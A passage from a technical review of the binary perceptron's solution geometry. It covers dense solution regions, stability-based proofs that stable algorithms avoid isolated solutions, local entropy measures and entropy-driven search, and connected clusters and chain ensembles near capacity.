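To decide between these possibilities, Baldassi and colleagues took solutions that the algorithms had returned and counted the other solutions around them. Their main experiment used coin-toss labels at a density of 0.4 and solutions from SBPI. With 1,001 weights, they ran random walks that flipped one weight at a time, stayed within the set of solutions, and reached distances proportional to $N$ from the start. They measured how fast the number of solutions grew with distance and estimated that exponentially many solutions surround the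 one that SBPI had returned. If anything, this estimate is too low, because the walks can't reach solutions that require flipping two or more weights at once.

They obtained a second estimate, with 10,001 weights, by running ordinary belief propagation with an added term that rewards agreement with the returned solution. Strengthening this term restricts the count to solutions closer to the returned one, so they could estimate the number of solutions at each distance by varying its strength. This estimate was higher than the one from the random walks, and both are well above $V(d)$, Huang and Kabashima's theoretical curve for a typical solution.

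Belief propagation is an approximation, so it could in principle have caused the mismatch. A comparison in the teacher-student setting is evidence against this. Baldassi and colleagues applied the same procedure around the teacher, which is itself a typical solution, and around a solution found by SBPI, with 1,001 weights and a density of 0.5. The estimates agreed with the theoretical curve around the teacher but were clearly higher around the SBPI solution.

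The small size of the networks is a more serious concern, because with a thousand weights even the teacher sometimes has a neighbour one flip away. But the average number of such neighbours is only 0.3 at a density of 0.4, so the teacher has none in at least 70 per cent of datasets, and in those a walk of single flips from it could not start. Having an occasional neighbour is also different from allowing walks that cover distances proportional to $N$, and the result at 10,001 weights supports the same conclusion. These experiments support the claim that the algorithms return members of dense regions, which is stronger than the claim that they avoid isolated solutions. The evidence is limited to particular algorithms, a few densities and networks of moderate size.

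### Stable algorithms and isolated solutions

The weaker claim now has a proof for a broad class of algorithms. Gong and colleagues consider the asymmetric perceptron with Gaussian patterns at any positive density and any margin. Write $G$ for the table of all pattern entries, each already multiplied by its label, and let $G'$ be an independent table of the same kind. The perturbed data are

$$\widetilde G = \sqrt{1-\eta}\;G + \sqrt{\eta}\;G'.$$

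The noise level $\eta$ goes to zero as $N$ grows, but more slowly than $(\log N)/N$. An algorithm is stable if, with probability approaching 1, running it on both datasets with the same random seed gives two outputs whose Euclidean distance is negligible compared with $\sqrt N$. For outputs of ±1, this means only a vanishing fraction of the weights change.

Gong and colleagues proved two theorems about such algorithms. In both, a solution is isolated if no other solution lies within $\iota N$ flips of it, where $\iota$ is any fixed fraction. An algorithm counts as locating an isolated solution if its output is close enough to it, which for outputs of ±1 means within $\iota N/36$ flips. The theorems therefore also cover algorithms that stop a few flips short of an isolated solution.

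1. A stable algorithm locates an isolated solution with probability at most $(3\sqrt{17}-9)/4 \approx 0.842$, up to a term that vanishes as $N$ grows.
2. If a stable algorithm locates some solution with probability approaching 1, the probability that it locates an isolated one approaches zero.

The proof of the 0.842 bound starts by assuming that a stable algorithm nearly always returns an isolated solution, both for the data $G$ and for the perturbed data $\widetilde G$. Stability keeps the two outputs close together, so a ball around the output for $G$ can be large enough to contain the output for $\widetilde G$ but smaller than the distance over which solutions are isolated. With some probability $S$ close to 1, this ball contains exactly one solution for $\widetilde G$.

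An isolated solution is also fragile. If every single flip breaks some pattern, at least one pattern must be close enough to the boundary for one flip to push it across. In units where a typical sum has size 1, that pattern's distance from the boundary is at most of order $\sqrt{(\log N)/N}$. The noise changes the sums by much more, about $\sqrt\eta$, so the pattern stays on the correct side with probability about 1/2, and the original solution solves the perturbed data with at most about that probability. The same bound holds for every other setting in the ball, since each violates at least one pattern of the original data.

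Because no single setting accounts for most of the probability $S$, one can divide the ball into two parts that each have a good chance of containing a solution of the perturbed data. The product of the two chances is at least $2S^2/9$. All settings in the ball are similar, so noise that helps one of them satisfy a pattern tends to help the others too. Pitt's inequality, a relative of the FKG inequality for Gaussian variables, turns this into a bound: the probability that both parts contain a solution is at least the product of the separate probabilities. But if both parts contain a solution, the ball contains at least two, which happens with probability at most $1-S$. Hence

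$$\frac{2S^2}{9} \le 1 - S,$$

and $S$ can't exceed 0.842. For $S = 0.99$, for instance, the left side is 0.22 and the right side 0.01.

For the second theorem, Gong and colleagues apply the same inequality to the event that a part of the ball contains no solution. If the algorithm returned isolated solutions with some fixed probability, both parts would also be empty with a fixed probability, and the algorithm would then fail on the perturbed data. This can't happen that often if the algorithm almost always succeeds. The bound is weak for finite failure rates, because the proof doesn't rule out that an algorithm that fails on only one dataset in a hundred million returns isolated solutions about a quarter of the time.

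The figure of 0.842 probably reflects the method of proof. Gong and colleagues expect the number of solutions near the output to be roughly Poisson after the perturbation, and a Poisson variable equals 1 with probability at most $1/e$, or about 37 per cent. They leave a proof that the true probability goes to zero as an open problem.

How much the theorems explain depends on which algorithms are stable. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and coauthors earlier proved that Kim and Roche's algorithm is stable, so it almost never returns an isolated solution. Algorithms whose outputs are polynomials in the pattern entries are also stable if the degree is small compared with $N/\log N$. According to a widely used conjecture, the failure of such polynomials to find isolated solutions indicates that finding one reliably takes time nearly exponential in $N$.

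Gong and colleagues expect the algorithms of Li, Schramm and Zhou, of Abbe, Li and Sly, and of Bansal and Spencer to be stable, but have not proved it. They make no such claim for SBPI, CP+R or the reinforced message-passing algorithms, which all make a long series of updates during which a small change in the data could grow. A complete proof that an efficient algorithm avoids isolated solutions thus exists for Kim and Roche's algorithm, at densities below 0.005. For the algorithms that reach densities of 0.69 to 0.75, the evidence that they avoid isolated solutions is still the count of neighbours.

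The theorems also imply little about the surroundings of the solutions that stable algorithms do return, which need only have one other solution within $\iota N$ flips. The result for the symmetric perceptron is even narrower. Each constraint is a two-sided band, so noise that helps one setting may push another out through the opposite edge, and Pitt's inequality no longer applies to the whole ball. It does apply within a ball so small that only one edge matters for each pattern. Gong and colleagues therefore obtain the 0.842 bound only for solutions with no other solution within about $\sqrt N/(\log N)^2$ flips, and under a stricter stability condition.

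### Finding a solution and sampling one

Finding a solution to the symmetric perceptron is a different task from drawing one uniformly at random. Polynomial-time algorithms find solutions at low constraint densities, but El Alaoui and Gamarnik (2024) proved in *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* that stable algorithms cannot sample solutions uniformly, even approximately, at any positive density below the capacity.

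Their proof compares how the flat measure and the algorithm respond to a small change in the data. A typical solution comes close to violating many patterns, and the change almost certainly makes it violate one. The solution is also isolated, so no other lies close by to replace it. With probability approaching 1, nearly every solution of the original data is more than $\delta N$ flips from any solution of the changed data, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. For Gaussian patterns, changing the entries by an amount of order $(\log N)/N$ is enough. The flat measure therefore moves far while the distribution of a stable algorithm's outputs hardly moves, so the two can't match on both datasets.

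El Alaoui and Gamarnik extended the result to certain Boolean circuits, which compute their output with layers of logic gates. It holds for polynomial-size circuits whose depth is at most a small constant times $\log N/\log\log N$, and for bounded-depth circuits that can be much larger. They believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can sample uniformly at any positive density, but proving this would separate two major complexity classes and is far out of reach. A Monte Carlo walk that stays on solutions and flips one weight at a time also fails, because it can't move between isolated solutions. Simulated annealing might still work in principle, though they expect it to need exponential time.

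They read the result as a sign that the solutions found by efficient algorithms must be highly atypical, but an algorithm can fail to sample uniformly and still return typical solutions. For example, an algorithm that drew its output at random from one particular half of the isolated solutions would be a poor sampler, but everything it returned would be isolated, like almost all other solutions. El Alaoui and Gamarnik recognised this gap and left open whether a stable algorithm could find any isolated solution. Gong and colleagues took up this question.

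Strong freezing does rule out uniform sampling by stable algorithms. If almost all solutions are isolated, a uniform draw is isolated with probability approaching 1, whereas a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. The same argument would apply to the asymmetric perceptron if strong freezing holds there. Gong and colleagues describe freezing in that model as widely believed but not yet proved, and Gong and Li's later preprint offers a proof.

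Another way to sample solutions comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For the perceptron, the method starts from noise and repeatedly estimates the average solution compatible with a noisy observation, while gradually making the observation more precise. If all the estimates are accurate, the process ends at a uniformly random solution. In *Sampling Through Algorithmic Diffusion in Non-Convex Perceptron Problems*, Straziota, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) used the replica method to analyse this process when approximate message passing supplies the estimates. They found that it always fails to sample uniformly in the binary perceptron. They attribute the failure to the overlap gap property of typical solutions, which means that pairs of these solutions can be very close or far apart but not at distances in between.

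This agrees with the stability argument, since El Alaoui and Gamarnik note that diffusion samplers are stable whenever their estimates change smoothly with the data. The method does work for a perceptron with continuous weights and a negative margin, which tolerates small errors. Straziota and colleagues found that it samples this model's solutions almost uniformly throughout the range of parameters where the simplest assumption about the replicas holds.

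## Local entropy: a measure that favours crowded solutions

Baldassi and colleagues wanted to describe the solutions that SBPI returns, so in 2015 they replaced the flat measure with one that makes a solution more probable the more other solutions surround it.

### Weighting a solution by its neighbours

For a solution $W$, let $\mathcal N(W,d)$ be the number of solutions that differ from it in exactly $dN$ weights. The new measure gives $W$ a probability proportional to $\mathcal N(W,d)^y$, where the number $y$ sets how much crowding counts. The corresponding free energy is

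$$F(d,y) = -\frac{1}{Ny}\,\log \sum_{W} \mathcal N(W,d)^y ,$$

where the sum runs over all solutions. Each $W$ in the sum is called a reference solution, because one counts outwards from it. As with $\log Z$, the theory averages this quantity over datasets.

When $y$ is close to zero, every solution that has at least one other at distance $dN$ gets nearly the same weight. Typical solutions then dominate because they are the most numerous, and the calculation reduces to Huang and Kabashima's curve $V(d)$. At $y = 1$ the sum counts pairs of solutions at distance $dN$, much as Huang, Wong and Kabashima had done. At large $y$ the reference solutions with the most others at that distance dominate the sum.

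For example, suppose that at some distance the solutions fall into three classes:

| Solutions in the class | Others at distance $dN$ from each | Total weight of the class | Dominates when |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{0.30N}$ | $e^{0.02N}$ | $e^{(0.30+0.02y)N}$ | $y < 2.5$ |
| $e^{0.20N}$ | $e^{0.06N}$ | $e^{(0.20+0.06y)N}$ | $2.5 < y < 3.75$ |
| $e^{0.05N}$ | $e^{0.10N}$ | $e^{(0.05+0.10y)N}$ | $y > 3.75$ |

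As $y$ rises, the measure moves to classes with fewer members and more crowded surroundings. Two entropies keep track of this trade. The local entropy $S_I$ is the average of $\frac1N\log\mathcal N(W,d)$ under the new measure, and it follows from the free energy by differentiation. Since $-yF$ equals $\frac1N \log\sum_W \mathcal N^y$,

$$S_I = -\frac{\partial (yF)}{\partial y} = \frac{\sum_W \mathcal N(W,d)^y\;\frac1N\log \mathcal N(W,d)}{\sum_W \mathcal N(W,d)^y}.$$

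The external entropy $S_E$ measures how many references dominate the sum. If there are $e^{NS_E}$ of them and each has $e^{NS_I}$ solutions at distance $dN$, the sum is about $e^{N(S_E + yS_I)}$. Taking logarithms gives $-yF = S_E + yS_I$, or

$$S_E = -yF - yS_I .$$

In the example, at $y = 3$ the middle class dominates, so $S_I = 0.06$, $S_E = 0.20$ and $-yF = 0.38$.

The number of references also limits how large $y$ can usefully be. A negative $S_E$ would mean $e^{-cN}$ references, with $c>0$, which is less than one, so an ordinary dataset would have none. In an exact calculation, $S_E$ would fall to zero as $y$ increases and stay there, because once the measure has reached the most crowded references, increasing $y$ has no further effect. In the replica calculation, $S_E$ becomes negative beyond some value $y^*$, which depends on the density and on $d$. Baldassi and colleagues take this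 as a sign that their assumptions fail beyond $y^*$, and they use $y = y^*$, where $S_E = 0$.

At $y^*$ the number of references grows more slowly than any exponential in $N$. It could still be large, since a count of $e^{\sqrt N}$ also gives $S_E = 0$ in the limit. Baldassi and colleagues infer that there is more than one reference because the overlap they calculate between two of them is below 1. The best-placed reference points are scarce, but the solutions around them number $e^{NS_I}$.

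### Crowded solutions at every density

The main result is that, at every density below the capacity, $S_I$ is positive at all sufficiently small nonzero distances, whereas $V(d)$ for a typical solution is negative there. With a teacher, $S_I$ is also positive at such distances for every density below 1.245. Close to $d = 0$, the $S_I$ curves for different densities nearly coincide with one another and with $H(d)$, the entropy of all weight settings at that distance. $S_I$ would equal $H(d)$ if there were no patterns to fit. This dense core shrinks as the density rises and vanishes at the capacity. At large distances, $S_I$ equals the entropy of the whole solution set, because typical solutions dominate the count around any reference.

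At densities up to about 0.77 in the storage setting, or about 1.1 with a teacher, $S_I$ rises steadily with distance until it reaches this plateau. At higher densities, the calculated curve falls over a range of distances, and the result is internally inconsistent there. At the edges of this range, the solutions around a reference are as close to one another as they are to the reference. Each of them would then have just as many solutions at distance $dN$ and could serve equally well as a reference. There would then be exponentially many references, which $y^*$ was chosen to rule out. At a density of 0.79, the curve also has a gap and is partly negative.

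To explain the change, Baldassi and colleagues speculate that the densest cores lie within one huge connected structure below a density of 0.77, and that this structure breaks up above that density, leaving the cores separate and hard to find.

### How much depends on the replica assumptions

The formulas for $S_I$ and $S_E$ are exact identities, and the requirement that $S_E$ not be negative follows from arithmetic alone. The curves, however, are predictions from the replica method under its simplest assumption about overlaps, replica symmetry, which here gives all pairs of the same kind the same overlap. For example, every pair of references shares one value, and every pair of solutions around the same reference shares another. This leaves nine coupled equations in the storage setting and thirteen with a teacher. The positive local entropy, the near-coincidence with $H(d)$ and the values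 0.77 and 1.1 all depend on replica symmetry.

The small-distance result has more reason to be trusted than the rest, because $y^*$ grows without bound as $d$ goes to zero. The calculation therefore stays consistent near the reference up to the largest $y$, where only the most crowded references count. At intermediate distances $y^*$ is finite, and Baldassi and colleagues think their values of $S_I$ there are probably too low.

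*Local entropy as a measure for sampling solutions in Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) also considers a version of the problem in which the reference need not be a solution. Assuming replica symmetry in this version gives badly wrong results, including positive local entropy above the capacity, where there are no solutions. A weaker assumption, which allows the references to split into clusters, removes this error and again gives a change at about 0.77. The calculation is still not fully consistent, because $S_E$ remains negative at every density, though it is much closer to zero and tends to zero at small distances.

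Stojnic (2025), in *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, recalculated the threshold using random duality theory and found nearly the same value. This method replaces the random data matrix with simpler random vectors, reducing the problem to optimising an explicit function of a few parameters. The approximation gets more accurate at each level, and Stojnic evaluated the second level. At a density of 0.77, he found exponentially many solutions at every distance he plotted. At 0.78, they disappear when the distance falls below about $0.0035N$ and return only at distances too small for his numerics to resolve.

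Stojnic's values also indicate how dense these regions are. With 10,000 weights, a local entropy of 0.0049 at 0.77 corresponds to about $10^{21}$ solutions exactly 50 flips from the best reference point. At 0.78 the local entropy is 0.0015, which corresponds to a few million. There are about $10^{135}$ weight settings at that distance. So near the threshold, almost none of the settings 50 flips out are solutions, even in the most crowded region, and the region resembles a problem without constraints only much closer in.

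This agreement is evidence that the replica algebra is right, but the two methods are not fully independent. Stojnic notes that his formulas become identical to the replica formulas when two of the replica parameters are close to zero, so both calculations may share the same error from stopping at an early level. He expects higher levels to make only tiny changes. His result also covers only the storage setting, so the value of 1.1 for the teacher-student setting has no such check. The result allows references that are not solutions, but it can still rule out solutions with exponentially many others at a given distance, because if no point has that many solutions at that distance, no solution does.

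### Solutions with room to spare

A solution with a large margin should have a dense neighbourhood. In units where a typical sum $W\cdot\xi$ has size 1, flipping $dN$ weights changes each sum by a random amount of about $2\sqrt d$. If every pattern has a margin of at least $\kappa$ in these units, a pattern becomes misclassified only when this change exceeds $\kappa$, which has a probability of roughly $e^{-\kappa^2/(8d)}$. For small $d$, this is far smaller than the fraction of patterns, of order $\sqrt d$, that become misclassified when the same number of weights is flipped in a typical solution.

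The calculation for the neighbours of the teacher extends to this case if one plants a solution with a given margin. At a density of 0.4, the contributions to the logarithm of the expected number of solutions at distance $dN$, per weight, are:

| $d$ | From the candidates | From the labels, margin 0 | From the labels, margin 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001021 | −0.002555 | about $-2\times10^{-54}$ |
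| 0.001 | 0.007907 | −0.008136 | about $-5\times10^{-9}$ |
| 0.01 | 0.056002 | −0.026357 | about −0.0024 |

With a million weights and a margin of 0.3, practically all of the $10^{442}$ settings exactly 100 flips away are solutions, whereas with a margin of zero almost certainly none are. At short distances, the labels reduce the count so little that it is almost indistinguishable from $H(d)$, as in the curves Baldassi and colleagues calculated. The largest attainable margin falls to zero at the capacity, which would also explain why the dense core shrinks and disappears there.

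These solutions are rare. At a density of 0.4, the average number of solutions is about $e^{0.416N}$, and the average number with a margin of at least 0.3 is about $e^{0.308N}$. With a thousand weights, about one solution in $10^{47}$ has a margin that large.

Gong and Li's theorem establishes strong freezing at every margin. This is consistent with the picture above because it concerns only distances between solutions that meet the same required margin. If that margin is 0.3, almost every solution is far from any other that meets it. Its many close neighbours have smaller margins, but they still classify the patterns correctly, so they count as solutions when no margin is required.

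Zecchina and Perrupato describe the resulting structure as nested. High-margin solutions are less frequent than typical ones and closer to one another. Each is surrounded by a small dense region of solutions with progressively lower margins, and the regions that algorithms can reach form where many of these small regions join. SBPI's extra rule for barely correct patterns fits this account.

### Searching by local entropy

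If crowded regions are easier to find than single solutions, one could search for crowding directly and ignore the training errors. The unconstrained calculation, in which the reference need not be a solution, suggests this would work. When the reference maximises the local entropy at distance $dN$, its probability of misclassifying a pattern falls exponentially to zero as $d$ shrinks. The centre of a sufficiently dense region is therefore almost certain to be a solution.

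Entropy-driven Monte Carlo puts this idea into practice:

1. It starts from a random weight setting.
2. Belief propagation estimates how many solutions surround that setting, with a term of strength $\gamma$ that gives closer solutions more weight.
3. The algorithm proposes to flip one weight, repeats the estimate and accepts the flip if the estimate rises.
4. When no single flip raises it, the algorithm increases $\gamma$, which narrows the neighbourhood, and continues from the same setting.

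This greedy version of the search uses the number of errors only to check whether it has finished. Baldassi and colleagues ran it on 100 datasets at each of several sizes from 201 to 1,601 weights and found a solution every time, at densities of both 0.3 and 0.6. At a density of 0.3, the number of steps grew like $N^{1.23}$, while for simulated annealing it grew exponentially. At 1,601 weights, their fitted curves give about 7 billion steps for annealing and 4,700 for the entropy-driven search, though each entropy-driven step takes much more computation because it requires a run of belief propagation. At a density of 0.6, annealing solved none of the problems with 401 weights.

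Their first paper reports that the greedy search avoids getting trapped up to a density of at least about 0.65, and that its running time grows almost linearly with $N$. Later measurements support near-linear growth at a density of 0.3, but at 0.6 the time grows as about $N^{1.74}$. The theory suggests the method should work up to about 0.75 if one also lowers a temperature gradually, but they did not test this.

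A second approach avoids estimating the entropy. If $y$ is a whole number, $\mathcal N(W,d)^y$ counts the ways of choosing $y$ solutions, with repeats allowed, that all lie at distance $dN$ from $W$. The reweighted sum therefore describes $y$ copies of the network tied to a common centre. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a method that runs several copies of an ordinary search at once and gradually strengthens an attraction between them. Copies that must stay close but keep fluctuating are drawn to regions with many good settings, because an isolated solution has room for only one position.

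With three copies and a density of 0.3, the number of steps simulated annealing needed grew like $N^{1.7}$ when the copies attracted each other, and exponentially when they did not. At 6,401 weights, the coupled copies took roughly 400,000 steps. The uncoupled copies solved nothing in a reasonable time, and based on the fitted curve they would need about 3 billion steps.

The same method works with a version of SGD that adjusts hidden continuous variables and uses their signs as weights. On a two-layer network with 1,605 binary weights, using seven coupled copies raised the highest density at which training succeeded from 0.3 to almost 0.6. Entropy-SGD later extended the idea to networks with continuous weights.

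Coupled copies also help explain reinforced belief propagation. Baldassi and colleagues showed that when the feedback always acts, with a strength $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the fixed points are the same as those of an approximate message-passing scheme for $y = 1/(1-\rho)$ copies with infinitely strong attraction. A strength of 0.9 corresponds to 10 copies and 0.99 to 100, so increasing the feedback amounts to increasing $y$. They call the exact match somewhat incidental, since in the theory the attraction should become infinite only gradually. Versions that increase the attraction gradually perform almost identically.

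### A Gibbs measure chosen after the fact

The reweighted measure gives a reference solution a probability proportional to $e^{-yE(W)}$, with $E(W) = -\log\mathcal N(W,d)$. This is the Gibbs formula with crowding in place of training errors and $y$ in place of $\beta$. Equilibrium statistical mechanics can therefore describe the solutions that algorithms find if we choose a different energy. However, the new measure is not simply the posterior for another prior, because $\mathcal N(W,d)$ depends on the training data and a Bayesian has to fix the prior before seeing them.

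Baldassi and colleagues also chose the energy after finding numerically that the solutions returned by algorithms lie in large clusters. They designed the measure to favour such solutions, so we should expect it to describe crowded solutions. A measure weighted to favour any other property of the returned solutions would agree with experiment on that property too.

The measure also predicts quantities it wasn't built to fit, such as how often the returned solutions misclassify new patterns when a teacher provides the labels. The calculation fixes $y$ by setting $S_E = 0$, and the result hardly depends on $d$ when $d$ is small, so there is little room to tune it. For 10,001 weights, the predicted error closely matches that of SBPI's solutions. This agreement supports the measure but doesn't show that SBPI samples from it. At a density of 0.4, the number of solutions around an SBPI solution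 is lower than the theoretical optimum, though some shortfall is expected because the theory chooses the best reference separately for each distance.

The success of the new search methods is a stronger result because it confirms what the calculation implied, that maximising local entropy alone would produce solutions. It also shows that crowded regions exist and that an algorithm can find them by searching for them. SBPI doesn't search for them explicitly, so its success still needs a separate explanation. The group that proposed the measure also ran nearly all of these tests.

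The threshold of 0.77 is close to the density of 0.75 at which the best algorithms stop working, but that limit was already known, and SBPI stops working at 0.69. Tests on new models are more informative. Zecchina and Perrupato review one such model, in which a layer of fixed random weights feeds a layer of binary weights that the algorithm trains. Local entropy predicts how many trainable weights the network needs for its dense regions to merge, and none of the tested algorithms could fit the data with fewer.

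In another test, a rule that wasn't designed to look for large dense regions fails to find them over part of the range where they exist. The test uses a network of ±1 units with random couplings, in which each unit repeatedly takes the sign of its total input, including a term of strength $J$ from its own current state. States that no longer change play the part of solutions. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, a master's thesis that Zecchina supervised, calculated local-entropy curves for this network and found that they become monotonic once $J$ exceeds a value between 0.07 and 0.1. Above that value, large dense regions exist, and a message-passing algorithm designed to seek them finds stable states. The network's own dynamics doesn't reach these states until $J$ is much larger, which Zecchina and Perrupato put at about 0.8.

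## Dense, connected and reachable are different properties

To explain why some solutions of the perceptron are easy to find, researchers have called them dense, connected or accessible, often as if these words meant the same thing. They describe different properties:

- A solution is in a dense region if exponentially many other solutions lie nearby.
- It is connected if one can get from it to a distant solution in steps that each change few weights, passing only through solutions.
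- It is reachable if an efficient algorithm that starts with no knowledge of the solutions ends there.

A region can be dense without being connected. About $e^{0.056N}$ settings differ from a given solution in exactly 1 per cent of the weights. Suppose we keep one of these settings, discard every other one within $0.001N$ flips of it, and repeat with those that remain. Each choice discards at most about $e^{0.008N}$ settings, so we keep at least $e^{0.048N}$. If the kept settings were the only other solutions nearby, the original solution would have a high local entropy. But with a million weights, moving from any solution to another would require more than 1,000 simultaneous flips.

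Connected solutions can also be unreachable. For example, changing all the weights from +1 to −1 one at a time, from left to right, produces a path of $N+1$ settings between opposite corners of the cube. If these were the only solutions, and the number of errors at other settings didn't indicate where they were, a search would have to try about $2^N/N$ settings to find one. This path isn't dense either, since each setting on it has only a few others close by.

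### A connected cluster that an algorithm reaches

Abbe, Li and Sly proved in *Binary perceptron* (2021) that at very low densities, the perceptron has connected solutions that an efficient algorithm can reach. They define a cluster as all the solutions that can be connected by flipping one weight at a time, with every intermediate step also a solution. In the symmetric model, for any band width, a low enough density guarantees a cluster containing two solutions that differ in every weight. In the asymmetric model, for any margin and any $\varepsilon > 0$, a low enough density guarantees a cluster containing two solutions that differ in at least $(1-\varepsilon)N$ weights. A version of Kim and Roche's multistage majority algorithm finds a member of such a cluster in time proportional to $N^2$.

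The cluster's width follows from how the algorithm works. It leaves a large first block of weights arbitrary and uses votes on the remaining weights to repair the sums. At zero margin, the repairs need about 13 per cent of the weights at a density of 0.0001 and 1.3 per cent at a density of 0.000001. Abbe and colleagues can reverse the entire first block by changing its weights one at a time, running the algorithm after each change, and linking consecutive outputs through further solutions. In the symmetric model this also reverses every later vote, so the two ends of the path differ in all $N$ weights. In the asymmetric model the first round of repairs doesn't depend on the arbitrary block, so the two ends can agree on the weights set in that round.

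Solutions in such a cluster are exponentially rare, because a path of single flips to a distant solution includes solutions at every distance in between, while almost all solutions have no others over a range of small distances. Abbe and colleagues could show this only for the symmetric model, but Gong and Li's later theorem extends it to the asymmetric one. An algorithm proven to find solutions in such a cluster therefore produces output from a rare and unusually well-connected set.

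However, the densities are tiny. Abbe and colleagues limit their algorithm to a density of 0.0001 for the asymmetric model at zero margin. For a symmetric band that permits sums up to $\sqrt N$ in absolute value, the limit is about $3 \times 10^{-9}$, compared with a capacity of 1.816. They left open whether other algorithms end up in the same cluster.

### Connected clusters near capacity

Abbe and colleagues also proved that connected clusters exist in the symmetric model at every density below capacity. These clusters have a diameter of at least $dN$, where $d$ is positive but may be very small. For the asymmetric model, the result depends on the unproved assumption that there is a sharp capacity at every margin and that it falls only slightly when the required margin increases slightly.

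These clusters form around solutions whose sums all lie well inside the band, so nearly all their close neighbours are solutions too. If every sum is at least $0.3\sqrt N$ from the edge of the band, the probability that $dN$ random flips push a given sum across it is roughly $e^{-0.3^2/(8d)}$, which stays below $1/N$ as long as $d$ is less than $0.3^2/(8\ln N)$. With a million weights, this allows about 800 single flips in almost any order. Because this limit on $d$ shrinks slowly as $N$ grows, the estimated paths fall slightly short of a fixed fraction of $N$, but by the theorem, carefully chosen paths reach a fixed fraction.

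Below capacity, some solutions always have room to spare, because narrowing the band slightly still leaves solutions. The clusters around these robust solutions therefore persist almost to capacity, but they may not help an algorithm, because entering one requires solving, or nearly solving, a stricter version of the original problem. The theorem does not give a way to reach a cluster from a random setting. The clusters may also be small and far apart, so being able to move around inside one is of little use to a search that starts elsewhere.

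### The surroundings of a robust solution

Robust solutions can have many neighbours even when no easy path connects them. In *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023), Damien Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues took a typical solution of a problem with a narrower band and counted the solutions of the original problem around it. Their theorem gives the count in the limit of low density, assuming without proof that the logarithm of the count varies little from dataset to dataset.

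At low density, the interesting bands are narrow. Let the half-width of the band be $\kappa = c\sqrt{\alpha/\ln(1/\alpha)}$ and measure distance by a number $s$, with $d = s\alpha/(4\ln(1/\alpha))$. The most robust solutions have sums that are practically zero compared with $\kappa$. Around one of them, the formula becomes, to leading order,

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\log(\text{solutions at distance } dN) \approx \frac{s}{4} + \ln \Pr\!\left(|Z| \le \frac{c}{\sqrt s}\right),$$

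where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian number. The first term counts the candidates. The second is the cost of keeping every sum inside the band after the flips have spread the sums out. The right-hand side takes these values:

| Distance $s$ | $c = 1.1$ | $c = 1.3$ | $c = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | −0.003 | 0.057 | 0.091 |
| 1 | −0.067 | 0.035 | 0.107 |
| 1.5 | −0.086 | 0.035 | 0.126 |
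| 3 | 0.005 | 0.147 | 0.261 |

With $c = 1.1$, there are no solutions over a range of intermediate distances. With $c = 1.3$, there are solutions at every distance shown, but their number dips and then recovers as the distance increases. With $c = 1.5$, the number rises steadily with distance. Barbier and colleagues solved the equations numerically and found that the gap closes at $c \approx 1.239$ and the dip disappears at $c \approx 1.429$.

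At a density of 0.01, these values correspond to half-widths of roughly 0.06 and 0.07, but solutions exist down to a half-width of about $10^{-30}$. Over nearly this entire range, even the most robust solutions have no other solutions within some range of intermediate distances. They can still have exponentially many solutions closer to them, and single flips connect them to some of these.

A steadily rising count doesn't show that a path exists. In *How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, Barbier (2024) pointed out that the solutions counted lie at distances proportional to $N$, and that a sequence of single flips isn't guaranteed to reach them. He also calculated that a solution is isolated if a positive density of its sums lies right at the edge of the band. As with a typical solution, each nearby candidate is then so unlikely to keep every sum inside the band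 that the number of candidates can't make up for it. A connected solution must therefore have sums that become rare towards the edge.

He then tested whether a simple search could leave a robust solution. The density was 0.5, for which solutions exist only if the half-width is above 0.31. He started the search at a typical solution for that narrowest band and widened the band to $\kappa$. The search then repeatedly picked a weight at random and flipped it only if the result still satisfied every constraint. In both theory and simulation, the search could lose all resemblance to its starting point along the simplest kind of path only if $\kappa$ was greater than about $\sqrt{0.91\ln N}$. This required width grows with $N$, from 2.9 for ten thousand weights to 3.5 for a million. Even a half-width of 2.9 makes the problem extremely easy, because the band excludes only about 0.4 per cent of random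 sums.

The starting solution in these tests isn't isolated, but in a narrower band the search stayed close to it when the number of attempted flips was proportional to $N$. Longer runs gave evidence of more complicated paths away from it. Barbier's later paper, *Finding the right path* (2025), instead describes the same simulations as showing that this search cannot escape a robust solution in polynomial time.

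### Counting chains instead of neighbours

The 2025 paper identifies a weakness in local entropy as a guide for algorithms. A reference solution may have many solutions around it, but those neighbours can be isolated themselves, so a search that moves in small steps can't use them. One could require the neighbours to have neighbours of their own, then require the same of those, and so on. Barbier turned this idea into a count of chains $W_0, W_1, \dots, W_K$ in which every member is a solution and

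$$\frac{W_j \cdot W_{j+1}}{N} = m \quad \text{for every } j.$$

The connected ensemble is the uniform probability measure over all such chains. Consecutive solutions differ in $(1-m)N/2$ weights, so letting $m$ approach 1 shortens the steps and excludes isolated solutions. For the ends of the chain to be far apart, the number of steps must grow like $1/(1-m)$. In the simplest geometry, which Barbier calls "no-memory", each solution is correlated directly only with the ones next to it, and the overlap after $k$ steps is $m^k$. With $m = 0.9995$, the overlap takes about 6,000 steps to fall to 0.05.

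A chain of solutions can continue at a step size where a typical solution has no neighbours. With a million weights, a density of 0.7, a half-width of 1 and $m = 0.9995$, each step changes 250 weights, and there are about $e^{2320}$ candidates for the next step. If the step starts from a typical solution, the expected number of candidates that satisfy all 700,000 constraints is smaller by a factor of about $e^{6300}$, so almost certainly none is a solution. In the middle of a chain, the sums have stayed inside the band for many steps and few are near the edge, so the chance that a given sum leaves the band in the next step is only about 0.001. The constraints then reduce the number of candidates by a factor of about $e^{700}$, which leaves around $e^{1600}$ solutions.

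The advantage of the chain grows as the steps get shorter. At short enough distances from a typical solution, the constraints always outweigh the number of candidates. Along a chain, the amount that the constraints subtract from the logarithm of the number of candidates shrinks like $1-m$. The logarithm itself shrinks more slowly, like $(1-m)\ln\frac{1}{1-m}$, so the effect of the constraints eventually becomes negligible in comparison.

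A search can leave a no-memory chain even when there is a next solution at every step. If more of the available solutions lead back towards earlier parts of the chain, the search will drift towards them and no longer follow the assumed geometry. Barbier finds that, at a half-width of 1, this instability begins at a density of about 0.74.

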